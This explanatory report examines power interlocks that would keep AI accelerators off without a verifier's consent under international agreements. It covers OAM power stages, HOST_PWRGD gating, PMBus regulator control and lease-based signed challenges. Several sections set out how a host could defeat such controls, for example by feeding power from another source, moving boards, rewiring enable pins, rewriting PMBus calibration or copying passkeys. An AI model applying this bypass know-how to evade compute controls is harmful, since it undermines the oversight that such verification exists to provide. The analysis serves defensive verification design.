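# Power interlocks for AI accelerators: can an external verification module keep a chip switched off?

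## What is a power interlock, and what would it be asked to do?

A power interlock is a switch in the power supply line of an AI accelerator that closes only while a separate device, the verification module, authorizes the accelerator to run. An accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200, is a processor for AI computation together with its memory and the small board they are mounted on. The module attaches to that board or to the server around it. While the switch is open, the accelerator has no usable power and cannot compute.

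Power interlocks come up in discussions of arms control for AI. Two states that distrust each other might agree to keep some of their accelerators idle, or to run them only for agreed purposes, while each keeps its own hardware in its own buildings. The host is the state or company that physically possesses the accelerators. The verifier is the party whose consent the module represents, which could be a rival state, a group of states or an inspectorate. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls these roles Prover and Verifier, and notes that under some agreements a state has to fill both at once.

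Negotiators would look to hardware because accelerators are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today, but they expect that five years of serious effort would make them verifiable, partly through new verification hardware inside data centres. A power interlock is one candidate for such hardware.

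*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) names two drawbacks of relying on the security features that accelerators already have: the verifier may not trust the chip's suppliers, and the host may have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure. Replacement is slow. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that accelerators with built-in verification hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the rest in frontier development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. A separate module could come from a source that both sides have audited, and it could be added to accelerators already in service. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge a drawback of retrofitting, which is that an attacker may find the added hardware easier to decouple from the accelerator, and the central question about power interlocks is how much easier.

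### What "off" has to mean

A verifier that wants accelerators off unless it consents is making three demands, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The mildest demand is that the accelerator stays off when the module refuses because the verifier has withheld consent. In this case, the board is intact and the module works. The natural arrangement is a lease, meaning consent that expires after a set time unless the verifier renews it. Petrie (2025) explains why in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which describes a design for switches inside the chip. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown locations that have shielding and no internet connection, so the default has to be off. In Petrie's scheme, the chip generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and passes it to the authorising party, which signs a licence valid only for that nonce. The chip checks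 the signature and adds to a stored usage allowance. This allowance starts at zero at power-on and falls with each authorised operation, and the chip halts when it runs out. An old licence doesn't work because its nonce no longer matches.

An external module could run the same exchange and count hours instead of operations. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken communications link does not stop legitimate work. But longer licences delay the effect of new rules. Petrie and Aarne point out that with a three-month licence, a host could ignore a rule change for up to three months. They also warn against timing a licence by counting the chip's own cycles, because a host could secretly leave the chip idle and save up permission for later.

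The accelerator must also stay off when the module is missing, which is harder to achieve because the host could unplug the module, cut its cable or let its battery run down. A module that works by sending a "stop" command fails in these cases, since removing the module also removes the command. Power has to depend on something the module actively supplies, and engineers do not normally design boards to need input from an external device before starting.

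The hardest requirement is that the accelerator stay off even when the host alters the board, for example by replacing the part that the module controls or feeding the chip from another supply. Cryptography can't prevent this. The nonce protects the message from the verifier to the module, but the module controls the power path through only a voltage on a wire or a current through a switch. A host that can reproduce that voltage or current no longer needs the verifier's consent. This is an engineering inference, not an experimental result, though it follows fairly directly from how a switch works. Better logic inside the module does not help. The verifier needs something that keeps the host's tools away from the board, such as an enclosure, or something that reveals tampering.

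### Covert and overt hosts

How much alteration to expect depends on what the host is trying to protect. Petrie and Aarne distinguish between covert and overt adversaries. A covert host wants to stay in the agreement, so it cheats only where it expects to go unnoticed. An overt host has left the agreement or is leaving it, and no longer cares whether it is caught.

The covert host must either alter boards in ways that pass inspection or alter so few that it can report them as "lost". Each extra technician it involves could become a whistleblower. These constraints are weaker for states than for companies. Petrie and Aarne think a state could put hundreds of specialists on a secret effort, and they note that even a company, Volkswagen, involved dozens of employees in its emissions deception. A covert state that helps design the verification hardware can also try to leave a subtle weakness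 in it for later use.

None of this restrains the overt host. It can assign thousands of experts to the problem, then apply a working method routinely across the whole fleet. The alterations can be crude and visible. Petrie's on-chip design is much more ambitious than a power switch, yet Petrie takes the main threat to be a clandestine non-state project with about a billion dollars, and lists a state openly unlocking its chips as the "ambitious" case. Rivals who sign a treaty have to plan for that case.

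The two adversaries call for different goals. Preventing use means the accelerator does not run, even if the host wants it to. Detecting use means it may run, but the verifier finds out and responds with whatever diplomatic, economic or military means it has. To detect use by checking compliance, Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough. Opening or altering it leaves signs that an inspector can find. To prevent use, which requires guarantees about the future, they think the enclosure must be tamper-responsive, meaning it detects an intrusion and permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker gets through.

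*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for treaties, as it is for the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors aim to discover the diversion of nuclear material and cannot physically block it. That seems right for a covert host, which has something to lose from discovery. But evidence of a breach is of almost no use against an overt host, which announces the breach itself. In that case the interlock can only delay the host, giving other states time to react before the accelerators are running again. Whether that delay lasts days or many months matters far more than whether a bypass is possible in principle.

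This is also why an interlock should be judged by how well it resists bypass at scale. Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing a secret may take only one compromised device, while getting around a licensing rule could mean modifying thousands or millions of accelerators. Petrie's security goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and O'Gara and colleagues describe frontier developers training on more than 100,000 H100s. A laboratory demonstration that someone can power a single accelerator without its module would therefore be weak evidence that the interlock fails at this scale. A better measure is the labour, parts and share of ruined boards per accelerator, multiplied by the size of the fleet.

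As a hypothetical example, if a bypass took a technician two hours per accelerator, 100,000 accelerators would take 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for a hundred people. If it took ten minutes, the same hundred people would finish in about a month. The number of chips multiplies whatever work the design adds to each bypass, so a quick bypass would still take fairly little labor at scale.

Ansari is reassured about this because editing the circuits of thousands of chips one at a time, with laboratory equipment such as a focused ion beam, is economically implausible even for a state. But that argument concerns circuits inside the silicon. Many power components on a board are millimetres across, and electronics factories routinely place and replace such parts, so the argument needs further support before it can apply to a power interlock.

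There is also no fixed number of accelerators below which cheating is harmless. Petrie and Aarne write that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that algorithms may improve rapidly, which would drastically increase what a given amount of hardware can do. An interlock that makes 100,000 bypasses impractical but leaves 2,000 feasible might not be good enough for long.

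### Why power?

Electricity reaches a data centre at high voltage, and a chain of converters lowers it in stages. The last stage is on the accelerator's own board, beside the chip, where voltage regulators take in a moderate voltage (12 volts on a consumer graphics card, as the hardware guide *epower v* explains) and put out the much lower voltage that the chip needs. Engineers call each supply voltage on a board a rail; the core rail, which feeds the computing logic, runs at roughly 1 volt or less. The regulators are close to the chip because delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, and losses in a conductor rise with the square of the current. A B200 dissipates up to 1,200 watts, which is 100 amperes at 12 volts but 1,200 amperes at 1 volt. A path with a resistance of a tenth of a milliohm would waste 1 watt at 12 volts and 144 watts at 1 volt. Not all of a chip's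 power goes through the core rail, so the real figures for that rail are somewhat lower. A module could in principle cut the supply on either side of this last conversion.

Power is an attractive place to put a lock because every accelerator needs it, whoever made the chip and whatever it is computing. The module does not have to understand the workload, and if it only opens and closes a switch, it does not have to see any of the host's data either. By contrast, Petrie and Aarne's proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, uses an auditable processor to monitor an accelerator inside a secure enclosure. The "Interlock" in their preferred design sits on the data path rather than switching power, so it has to keep up with the traffic there. On an H100, that is about 128 gigabytes per second on the link toward the wider network, 900 between neighbouring accelerators, and some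 3,000 to the chip's memory. Faster accelerators may require a faster Interlock. A power switch does not have to keep up with data traffic, although it must carry the current or control the circuits that do.

A power interlock can only allow or block power to an accelerator. It cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, so the verifier needs some other basis for deciding when to allow power. Unlike a cryptographic key, which only its holder has, the required power can come from another source. The chip works as well on 1 volt from the host's own regulator as on 1 volt from the approved one.

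### Existing designs

Cutting a processor's power automatically is ordinary engineering. Seasonic's *OptiGuard™*, a feature of computer power supplies, monitors the current on each pin of a graphics card's power connector and protects the owner from a fault by cutting the supply when the current passes a critical threshold. Little has been published, however, on making the supply depend on an outside party's consent, against the owner's wishes.

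Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates the feasibility of each. None of the 20 is a switch on the board's power supply. The taxonomy does cover power measurement. Facility meters can already reveal large clusters, but Ansari notes that they cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a rate of false alarms. The taxonomy also covers off-switches built into the chip, which it rates as "requires R&D". A plausible power-supply switch without a working prototype would get the same rating on Ansari's scale.

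A limited search of arXiv and the web found no published design or prototype of an accelerator power supply that delivers power only with a verifier's consent. The search did not cover patents or news, and companies or governments may have unpublished work. For now, claims about how such an interlock would behave are mostly engineering inference, with some support from experiments on related hardware. The treaty uses come from proposals.

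The most similar proposals also rely on permission that expires, but they enforce it elsewhere in the machine. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) puts the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, and argues that existing chips with the right security features could support it within a year. The forum post *Crypto-fed Computation* describes locks inside the chip that need a steady stream of cryptographic keys. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) is closer in form to a power interlock, with an auxiliary processor inside a securely assembled chassis that determines compliance. Petrie and Aarne mention a retrofitted flexHEG prototype that measures power consumption but does not control it. A talk at the security conference Security BSides Las Vegas (2025) covered a more drastic option, destroying the hardware when someone tampers with it. US congressman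 Bill Foster has called for time-limited chip licences and international cooperation on licensing, in a talk summarised in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025).

The closest working prototype is probably *WADJET* (2026), which puts a gate in front of a small accelerator on a reprogrammable chip. To start a job, software has to hand the gate a sealed packet with the right sequence number, and the gate then writes the command to the accelerator. This works only if software has no other route to the accelerator's control registers, so the design gives those registers no address that the processor can reach. A power interlock would likewise need to ensure that electricity has no other route to the chip, even when the host can add wires to the board.

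## Where along the power path could a module cut the accelerator off?

Electricity reaches an accelerator through a series of stages, and a module could interrupt it at any of them. Alternating current enters the building, and power supplies in the rack convert it to direct current at roughly 48 to 54 volts. The current then passes through a baseboard, the large circuit board that several accelerators plug into. The accelerator's own board usually has a protection switch at its input. The voltage regulators come next, and a circuit called a power sequencer turns them on in the order the chip needs. A switch at the start of this path would control thousands of accelerators, while a switch at the end would control a single accelerator but stay with it wherever the host moved it.

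### Switching off a building or a rack

A switch on the building feed requires no change to any computer, but it can only cut off everything on the feed at once. A 10-megawatt feed could supply at most about 8,300 B200s at 1,200 watts each, and fewer in practice because cooling, networking and ordinary processors also draw power. If the verifier wanted to let only half of the accelerators run, the host would have to rewire the building to put the other half on a separate feed. The host could also escape the interlock by moving its servers to another building.

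A module could cut power more selectively at the rack supplies. The *Open Rack V3 48V PSU Specification* covers supplies that take in alternating current for a 48-volt rack. It comes from the Open Compute Project, an organisation through which data-centre operators and their suppliers publish shared hardware designs. The project's M-CRPS power-supply design has an option for a 54-volt output, according to its revision notes. A module could turn off a whole rack by commanding its supplies, but it would need to command all of them, because operators install spares so that the rack keeps running when one stops.

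Rack power supplies contain small processors that run firmware, and manufacturers have begun to secure it. One abstract in *APEC 2027 Industry Session Proposal* (Quinn and Swenson, 2026), which outlines conference talks on the security of power electronics, describes M-CRPS as among the first industry-standard supplies with cybersecurity requirements. These include secure boot, in which the supply checks its firmware before running it, and attestation, in which it proves to the rest of the system what firmware it is running. These measures protect the firmware from outsiders, but they don't let a verifier keep the power off. For that, someone would have to add a check for the verifier's consent to the firmware, and the verifier would have to trust whoever signs that firmware.

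### The accelerator's input

The Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75* (March 2023), a public standard, documents the next stages in some detail. It defines a common format for accelerators, the OCP Accelerator Module (OAM). AMD, Intel and Meta are among the contributors. Supermicro's *PCIe Interface*, part of a server manual, lists one accelerator card, the HL-325L, as compliant with version 2.0. Nvidia is not among the contributors and has its own board format, so its pin names and limits will differ, but the same general stages should be present.

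An OAM accelerator is a 102 by 170 millimetre board that plugs into the baseboard through two connectors, which carry all of its power and signals. The main supply, labelled P48V in the pinout, runs at 44 to 59.5 volts and can deliver up to 1,000 watts over 100 pins. At full power, it carries about 23 amperes at 44 volts, or 17 amperes at 59.5 volts. A smaller 3.3 volt supply provides up to 10 watts, and an optional 12 volt supply provides up to 50 watts.

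Earlier accelerators could run from 12 volts alone. Facebook's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules*, which introduced OAM, gave limits of 350 watts at 12 volts and 700 watts at 48 volts, and the Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Design Specification v1.5* kept those limits. In version 2.0, the 12-volt supply is only auxiliary. The change helps interlock designers because a 1,000-watt accelerator would draw 83 amperes at 12 volts, and a switch for 23 amperes can be smaller and run cooler.

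The switch must also tolerate brief surges. In the Open Compute Project's example, an accelerator may draw twice its rated power for up to 20 microseconds, 1.5 times for up to 5 milliseconds, and 1.1 times for up to 20 milliseconds. A 1,000-watt accelerator at 44 volts could therefore peak at about 45 amperes, so a switch that tripped at 30 amperes would shut down legitimate work.

The switch could sit on the baseboard. The reference design holds eight accelerators, so a single switch for all of them would carry about 180 amperes at 44 volts, while eight separate switches would let the verifier keep some accelerators off while others run. Compliant baseboards should already have some means of cutting power to accelerators. When an accelerator overheats catastrophically, it is supposed to shut down its own rails and signal this on its THERMTRIP# pin, after which the baseboard should turn off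 every supply to it. A module could perhaps take over that mechanism, though whether it works on one accelerator at a time depends on the baseboard's design.

A module could also cut power at the protection switch on the accelerator's own board. Engineers call this switch an electronic fuse or, when a separate chip drives it, a hot-swap controller. It limits the rush of current when the board first gets power, and it opens if something downstream fails. Some of these parts already accept commands over PMBus, a standard two-wire bus for configuring, monitoring and switching power components. Texas Instruments' *TPS25990* (2022) is one such electronic fuse, and the System Management Interface Forum's *PMBus® Application Profiles & Application Notes* include a profile for hot-swap controllers. A module that controls the existing switch adds nothing to the main current path, so it causes no extra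 heat or voltage drop there.

Disconnecting the main input would leave the two small supplies connected. Together they provide at most 60 watts, which might power some auxiliary circuits but is too little to run a 1,000-watt accelerator anywhere near its normal speed. A cautious design would disconnect these supplies as well.

OAM is designed to let accelerators from different makers fit baseboards from different makers. An interlock on the baseboard therefore controls power only to that baseboard's socket, and the host can avoid it by moving the accelerator to an ordinary baseboard. This gives the verifier a reason to prefer a switch on the accelerator's side of the connector, or some way of keeping the two boards together.

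A retrofit might avoid altering either board by putting a thin adapter between them. But the same two connectors also carry 172 pairs of high-speed signal wires, which the adapter would have to pass through. These signals weaken as they travel, and in one example in the OAM specification, a link between two accelerators may lose 30 decibels in total, with 8 allotted to each accelerator and 14 to the baseboard. An adapter would use up part of that allowance by adding a second set of connectors at each end. It would also raise the accelerator and its heatsink, and the specification allows only two spacings between the boards, 5 and 8 millimetres. An adapter would therefore be harder to build than its function suggests, though this is an engineering inference, and a baseboard with short signal paths might leave room for the extra loss.

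### The sequence that turns an accelerator on

An accelerator does not start merely because 48 volts have arrived. Two signals control and report the process, and their names invite confusion. In HOST_PWRGD, "host" means the server, and has nothing to do with the state or company that owns it. In MODULE_PWRGD, "module" means the accelerator itself, and not the verification module. The Open Compute Project sets out this sequence:

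1. The baseboard brings all the supplies it provides within their limits.
2. The baseboard raises HOST_PWRGD, short for "host power good".
3. The regulators on the accelerator start. Its internal voltages rise, and the baseboard's reference clocks begin to run.
4. Once all of those voltages are within their limits, the accelerator raises MODULE_PWRGD.
5. At least 100 milliseconds later, the baseboard releases a reset signal, PERST#, and the accelerator can begin to communicate with the server.

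The pinout describes HOST_PWRGD as the accelerator's "Power Enable" signal, and a note to the sequence confirms that it enables the voltage regulators on the accelerator's board. It is therefore an obvious point for a power interlock. A designer could add a simple logic gate to the baseboard so that HOST_PWRGD goes high only if the supplies are good and the verification module allows it. The gate would handle one 3.3-volt signal, whereas a switch in the main supply would have to carry 23 amperes. Because each accelerator has its own HOST_PWRGD pin, one module could control eight accelerators separately.

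MODULE_PWRGD runs in the opposite direction and could serve as a check. If it goes high while the verification module is withholding authorization, either power has reached the accelerator's regulators by another route or the signal is false. Blocking MODULE_PWRGD would be a poor way to keep the accelerator off, because a compliant baseboard would hold the accelerator in reset but every rail would already be on.

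OAM also has pins that can reduce an accelerator's power but not turn it off. Two of them, together called PWRRDT#, select one of four levels, from normal operation to the maximum reduction, and each product defines what the levels mean. These pins might suit an agreement that allows accelerators to run slowly, but their default state is normal power.

On the accelerator's board, one enable signal has to start many rails. The power sequencer does this by raising a separate enable signal for each regulator or group of regulators, in a fixed order with set delays. Some sequencers also take PMBus commands. Texas Instruments' *UCD91160, UCD91320* (2025) lists support for OPERATION, the command that switches outputs on and off. Controlling the sequencer allows the rails to go down in their proper order, whereas if the 48-volt switch is opened, the order depends on how much charge each part of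 the board has stored.

### The last conversion

A switch after the regulators is impractical. At the core rail's currents, a 0.1-milliohm switch could waste up to 100 watts on a 1,000-watt accelerator. The same switch at the 44-volt input would waste about 0.05 watts.

A switch there is also unnecessary, since the regulator is already a set of switches. In a high-current regulator, a controller chip directs many power stages that work in parallel. Each stage connects and disconnects the input voltage at high speed, and coils and capacitors smooth the result into a steady low voltage. The number of stages depends on the design. If each supplied 50 amperes, for instance, a 1,000-ampere rail would need 20. When the controller stops directing them, the output falls and the chip loses power. At this end of the path, then, an interlock works by withholding an instruction. (Some designs move the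 regulator into the chip's package, which changes what a host would have to replace and deserves separate treatment.)

A board with several regulators may need only one control wire. Texas Instruments recommends tying together the control pins of *TPS546B26* (2024) regulators when they are stacked to share a load, so one signal can start or stop the whole stack.

### Enable pins and PMBus commands

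Either an enable pin or a PMBus command can start a regulator. The enable pin, which PMBus documents call the CONTROL pin, is the simpler method. The regulator runs while the pin is at its "on" voltage and stops otherwise. PMBus links regulators to system controllers through commands that work across many manufacturers' chips, according to AMD's *Power Management Bus and I2C* (2025). The most relevant command here is OPERATION.

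A setting called ON_OFF_CONFIG determines how the regulator combines the bus command and the enable pin. Texas Instruments' *TPS544C26* (2022) can respond only to the command, only to the pin, or to both, in which case it starts only when both are on and stops when either goes off. The last option is very close to what an interlock needs. The verification module could control the enable pin while the server's own controller kept the bus, and the accelerator would run only when both signals were on. The regulator would need no new circuitry, but someone would have to reroute the wire to the enable pin.

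The Texas Instruments TPS546B26 can also be set to start whenever its input has power, regardless of the control pin, which would defeat the purpose. An interlock therefore has to secure the setting as well as the pin. Regulators also keep their settings in permanent memory or read them from the wiring of certain pins, and they can power up without any communication on the bus, according to Electronic Design's *The Basics Of PMBus Design*. This helps ordinary servers start faster.

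PMBus gives a module more than an on/off switch. In the System Management Interface Forum's *PMBus Power System Mgt Protocol Specification* (2015), OPERATION also selects which of four stored or incoming values sets the output voltage. The regulator then makes a series of corrections, which amount to

V = V_selected + V_trim + V_calibration − (droop × I_out),

where I_out is the output current and the droop term lowers the voltage slightly as the load grows. Finally, the regulator holds the result between a minimum and a maximum, both of which are also PMBus settings. One of the four values comes from a separate bus for adjusting voltage during operation. A module that issues only the on/off command would therefore share control of the rail with whatever else can write to these buses.

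The bus can also carry measurements back to the module, which could use them to confirm that a rail is off. In the 2015 specification, the reported output current is

I_reported = V_sense / gain + offset,

where V_sense is a small voltage proportional to the current. The regulator's manufacturer or the board's builder sets the gain and offset by PMBus command to correct for small errors. But this means that anyone with permission to write those two values can change the reading without changing the current. A module that relies on the regulator's own measurements needs control over the calibration too.

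### Can a regulator tell who is commanding it?

With an enable pin, it cannot, because the voltage on the pin is the same whoever supplies it.

For most of PMBus's history, its commands were no better in this respect. The System Management Interface Forum's *PMBus® Specification Working Group Addressing Security Concerns* (2023) states that since 2005 the standard had relied on the security of the controllers attached to the bus, to keep communication simple. PMBus has a WRITE_PROTECT command, but Microchip's *PMBus Commands* describes it as a guard against accidental changes. Even its strictest setting still accepts new WRITE_PROTECT commands, so any controller that can write to the bus can lift the protection. An explainer from Texas Instruments groups WRITE_PROTECT with error checking under "data-security", although both offer less protection against a deliberate opponent than that term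 suggests.

Revision 1.5 of the standard is meant to change this. The Forum announced its plans in a 2023 statement, after researchers at the University of Birmingham had used a flaw in a server's management controller to send harmful commands to its power supplies. The revision would let designers authenticate the devices on the bus, restrict which commands a device accepts, and optionally require cryptographic authentication of the commands themselves. The Forum expected to publish it later that year, but the System Management Interface Forum's *Current Specifications*, an undated web page, lists 1.4 as the current published revision.

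Texas Instruments' *TPS546C25* (2024) already reports compliance with Parts I and II of PMBus revision 1.5, but the functions most useful to a verifier appear to be in Part IV. According to a talk abstract by Robert Santucci of Intel, which Quinn and Swenson include in their proposal, Part IV covers attestation of the regulator and its firmware, secure firmware updates, and access control that can restrict particular commands to particular controllers. By July 2026, the System Management Interface Forum was listing a 112-page application profile for secure PMBus devices. However, Flex's *Technical Reference PMBus BMR 684 B* (2026), which covers a current power module, still refers to revision 1.2.

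One of the new commands, PASSKEY, offers only modest protection on the Texas Instruments TPS546B26. It is a password of up to 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values, and the regulator rejects all further attempts after three wrong ones, so simple guessing won't work. But the password locks only the write-protection settings and, optionally, the command that saves settings to permanent memory. It is not sent with each instruction to turn on. The controller also sends it over the bus as an ordinary four-byte value, so a device monitoring the bus at the time could presumably copy it. A module could use PASSKEY to stop other controllers from changing the regulator's configuration, but this is much weaker protection than the signed, single-use licences in Petrie's scheme.

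In December 2025, the computer-management standards body DMTF (2025) announced an authorization specification that lets a device check whether a requester has permission to use a protected function. OAM accelerators already use other DMTF protocols for monitoring and firmware updates, so their makers could conceivably extend this one to power control.

Cryptographic authentication of each command would be an improvement over an enable pin. The regulator itself would check the verifier's authorization, so controlling the wires between the module and the regulator would not help the host bypass the check. The final step would still be a plain electrical signal, now inside the regulator, that makes the power stages switch. The check works only while that regulator supplies the accelerator.

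### Comparing the switching points

For accelerators already in service, HOST_PWRGD or its equivalent looks like the cheapest point to retrofit, because the signals are small, the baseboard already generates them, and the accelerators don't need to be altered. The weakness is that the interlock is on the baseboard rather than the accelerator. For new accelerators, a manufacturer could put the control on the accelerator's own board, ideally in a regulator that authenticates the commands it receives. The building and rack switches are useful mainly as a second layer, or for an agreement that idles whole facilities.

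In the table, the OAM signals and the eight-accelerator layout come from the specification. The currents are calculated from the specification's limits, and the rest is engineering inference.

| Switching point | What the module would control | Accelerators per switch | Modification required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building feed | The main breaker or switchgear | Up to thousands | The building's electrical installation |
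| Rack supplies | Every power supply that feeds the rack | All those in the rack | The supplies or their firmware |
| Baseboard's 48-volt supply | A switch for about 23 amperes per accelerator, or 180 for eight | One or eight, depending on the layout | The baseboard |
| HOST_PWRGD | One 3.3-volt signal for each accelerator | One per signal; one module could handle all eight | A gate in the baseboard's wiring |
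| Accelerator's input protection switch | Its control pin or its PMBus commands | One | The accelerator's board |
| Power sequencer | Its start signal or its PMBus commands | One | The accelerator's board, and perhaps the sequencer's settings |
| Regulator enable pin | One signal for each regulator or stack of regulators | One | The accelerator's board and the regulator's on/off setting |
| Regulator over PMBus | On/off commands, voltage and configuration | One | Bus wiring and regulator settings; a newer regulator if commands require authentication |

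## What keeps an unaltered accelerator off when the module is absent or refuses?

On an unaltered board, an accelerator can stay off without receiving an off signal. The designer uses a normally-off power switch, which closes only while the verification module drives it.

### The normally-off circuit

An interlock could, for example, use HOST_PWRGD, the signal that enables an OAM accelerator's regulators. A logic gate on the baseboard would combine this signal with the module's permission. Under the Open Compute Project's thresholds for 3.3-volt signals, the accelerator reads anything above about 2.3 volts as "on" and anything below about 1 volt as "off". The gate would have similar thresholds.

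A wire with nothing attached can drift to either side of those thresholds. The designer therefore adds a pull-down resistor, a small part that connects the permission wire to ground and holds it near zero volts unless something drives it higher. If the module is missing or dead, the resistor pulls the wire low and the regulators stop. The resistor has to be on the baseboard, because a resistor inside the module would be removed with it. A switch in the 48-volt supply can work the same way, using a transistor that conducts only while the module applies a control voltage.

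A module that instead sends an "off" command can't keep the chip off once the host removes the module. Restarts are a problem even when the module is present, because a regulator that starts whenever it has input power will be running before the module can send anything.

Commercial GPU licensing often uses this permissive default. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* says that a virtual machine with a virtual workstation software licence scheme starts with its GPU at full capability. After 20 minutes without a licence, programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computation, slow down. After 24 hours, CUDA stops working. This delay helps a paying customer with a network fault, but under a treaty it would allow a period of unlicensed use after every restart.

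A normally-off switch can also fail in the "on" position. If the module's software freezes while its output is high, the accelerator could keep running after the lease expires. The module could instead send pulses, which a small circuit converts into a steady "on" signal only while they continue. The pulses should come from the same routine that checks the lease, since an independent timer might keep producing them after the rest of the program stopped. Power transistors can also fail as short circuits, so a cautious designer would put two in series. These measures are inferred from ordinary fail-safe design, and they protect against faults rather than against the host.

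### One consent cycle

The module keeps the switch closed only during a valid lease. An external module could renew its lease as follows, adapting the exchange that Petrie proposes for circuits inside the chip:

1. Some time before the lease ends, the module generates a random challenge and notes the time on its internal clock.
2. The host passes the challenge and the module's identification number to the verifier.
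3. If the verifier consents, it signs the challenge, the identification number and the length of the new lease.
4. The host returns the signed message, and the module checks the signature against a public key that its manufacturer built in.
5. If the signature is valid, the module extends the lease, discards the challenge and continues to hold the switch closed.
6. If no valid message arrives in time, the lease runs out and the module stops driving the switch.

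The verifier can refuse by sending nothing. The host, which carries the messages, can delay or lose them but cannot forge the verifier's signature.

The host could, however, save a signed message for later. Suppose the verifier signs a 24-hour lease on Monday and refuses all requests from Tuesday on. If the lease ran from the moment of delivery, the host could deliver Monday's message on Friday and run the accelerator until Saturday. The module can prevent this by counting the 24 hours from when it issued the challenge and by allowing only one open challenge at a time.

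Old messages are useless if challenges never repeat. Petrie suggests 128 random bits, which allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. A million modules that each renewed once a day for five years would use about 1.8 billion challenges, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one would be roughly 5 in 10³⁰. This estimate assumes the random number generator works properly, which Petrie concedes can be difficult to verify. Combining the random number with a permanent counter would rule out repeats even if the generator were faulty.

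The signature check needs little hardware. Petrie cites a circuit with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, and the module needs to store only a public key, so reading its memory would not let a host sign its own leases. The clock needs more care, because the host must not be able to slow or reset it. Petrie and Aarne require a reliable real-time clock for their monitoring processor. A simpler clock is enough for a lease module, which needs to track only the time since its last challenge, not the date. If the module loses power and can no longer measure how much time has passed, it should treat the lease as expired.

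*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* instead proposes letting each chip store several licences in advance to avoid interruptions. Each licence is numbered so that the chip can recognise one it has already used. The chip can then keep running during a long communications failure, but it can also keep running after a refusal until its stored licences run out, so storing three one-day licences has the same effect as a three-day lease.

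Parts of this cycle already exist in commercial products. Besides Nvidia's software, O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some of a chip's functions. Neither product is evidence of whether licensing would withstand a state's attempts to bypass it.

### How long should a lease last?

With a 24-hour lease, a refusal can take up to 24 hours to take effect. If the lease lasts L hours and the module renews every R hours, the accelerator keeps running for between L − R and L hours after the verifier stops consenting. A broken communications link has the same effect as a refusal, because in both cases the module receives nothing. The site can therefore count on running through an outage only if it lasts less than L − R hours.

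The examples in the table assume that the verifier answers each request promptly. The shortest and longest leases, 10 minutes and 7 days, match the limits that Nvidia allows for its virtual workstations. Nvidia's default is one day.

| Lease | Renewal interval | Delay after a refusal | Outage the site can count on surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 to 7 days | 6 days |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 to 24 hours | 18 hours |
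| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 45 to 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 8 to 10 minutes | 8 minutes |

A shorter lease makes a refusal take effect sooner but reduces the length of outage the system can tolerate. With a 10-minute lease, a damaged cable could stop an entire data centre, which would be costly for the host. A longer lease gives the host time to send messages by another route. Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying storage devices by hand, which is practical because the messages are so small. The challenges for 100,000 modules would total 1.6 megabytes.

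With a 24-hour lease, 100,000 accelerators could still perform up to 2.4 million accelerator-hours of work after a refusal. DeepSeek's V3 training run took about 2.75 million. The host could not simply compress that run into a day, because training does not divide perfectly among more chips, but a verifier worried about a sudden breakout would probably want a lease of hours rather than days.

Before the lease ends, the verifier could also send a signed stop order, which would help if it had discovered an urgent safety problem and the host cooperated by delivering the order. A hostile host would discard it, so the lease still sets the longest possible delay before the chip stops.

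An accelerator can keep running with restrictions after its licence expires. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that leave the chip running at reduced capacity when they expire, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes falling back on a simple, restrictive set of rules. A power interlock can't apply rules to a workload, but it could use OAM's power-reduction pins to slow the accelerator during the last part of a lease. Because those pins default to normal power, slowing should come before the cutoff and not replace it.

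### How quickly does the chip stop?

Once the lease has expired, the chip stops almost immediately. The only delay comes from energy stored in the board's capacitors, which hold

E = ½CV²,

where C is the capacitance and V is the voltage. As an illustration, 10 millifarads at 54 volts holds about 14.6 joules. An accelerator drawing 1,000 watts would use that up in at most 15 milliseconds.

The real delay would probably be shorter. If the module opens a switch in the main supply, the voltage falls as the capacitors drain, and OAM accelerators need at least 44 volts to draw their full 1,000 watts. The capacitors can deliver only about 4.9 of their 14.6 joules before the voltage drops below that level, enough for about 5 milliseconds at full power.

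If the module withdraws HOST_PWRGD instead, the regulators stop and most of the energy on the 54-volt side never reaches the chip, leaving it only the charge on its own side of the regulators. At 1,000 amperes, 10 millifarads on a 1-volt core rail would drain in about 10 microseconds. Some regulators can also be programmed to delay shutdown or lower the voltage gradually, and an interlock would have to keep those times short. Even so, the lease accounts for nearly all of the time between a refusal and the chip losing power.

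### Orderly shutdown and lost memory

When an accelerator suddenly loses power, its main memory, which needs constant refreshing, usually loses its contents within seconds, although cold slows the decay. In a training run, those contents can include the model's weights and the intermediate results of the current step. Copies on the server's drives survive, so a refusal stops the computation but doesn't delete the model. The host can resume from its last saved copy on other accelerators, if it has them, or on the same one if the verifier consents again.

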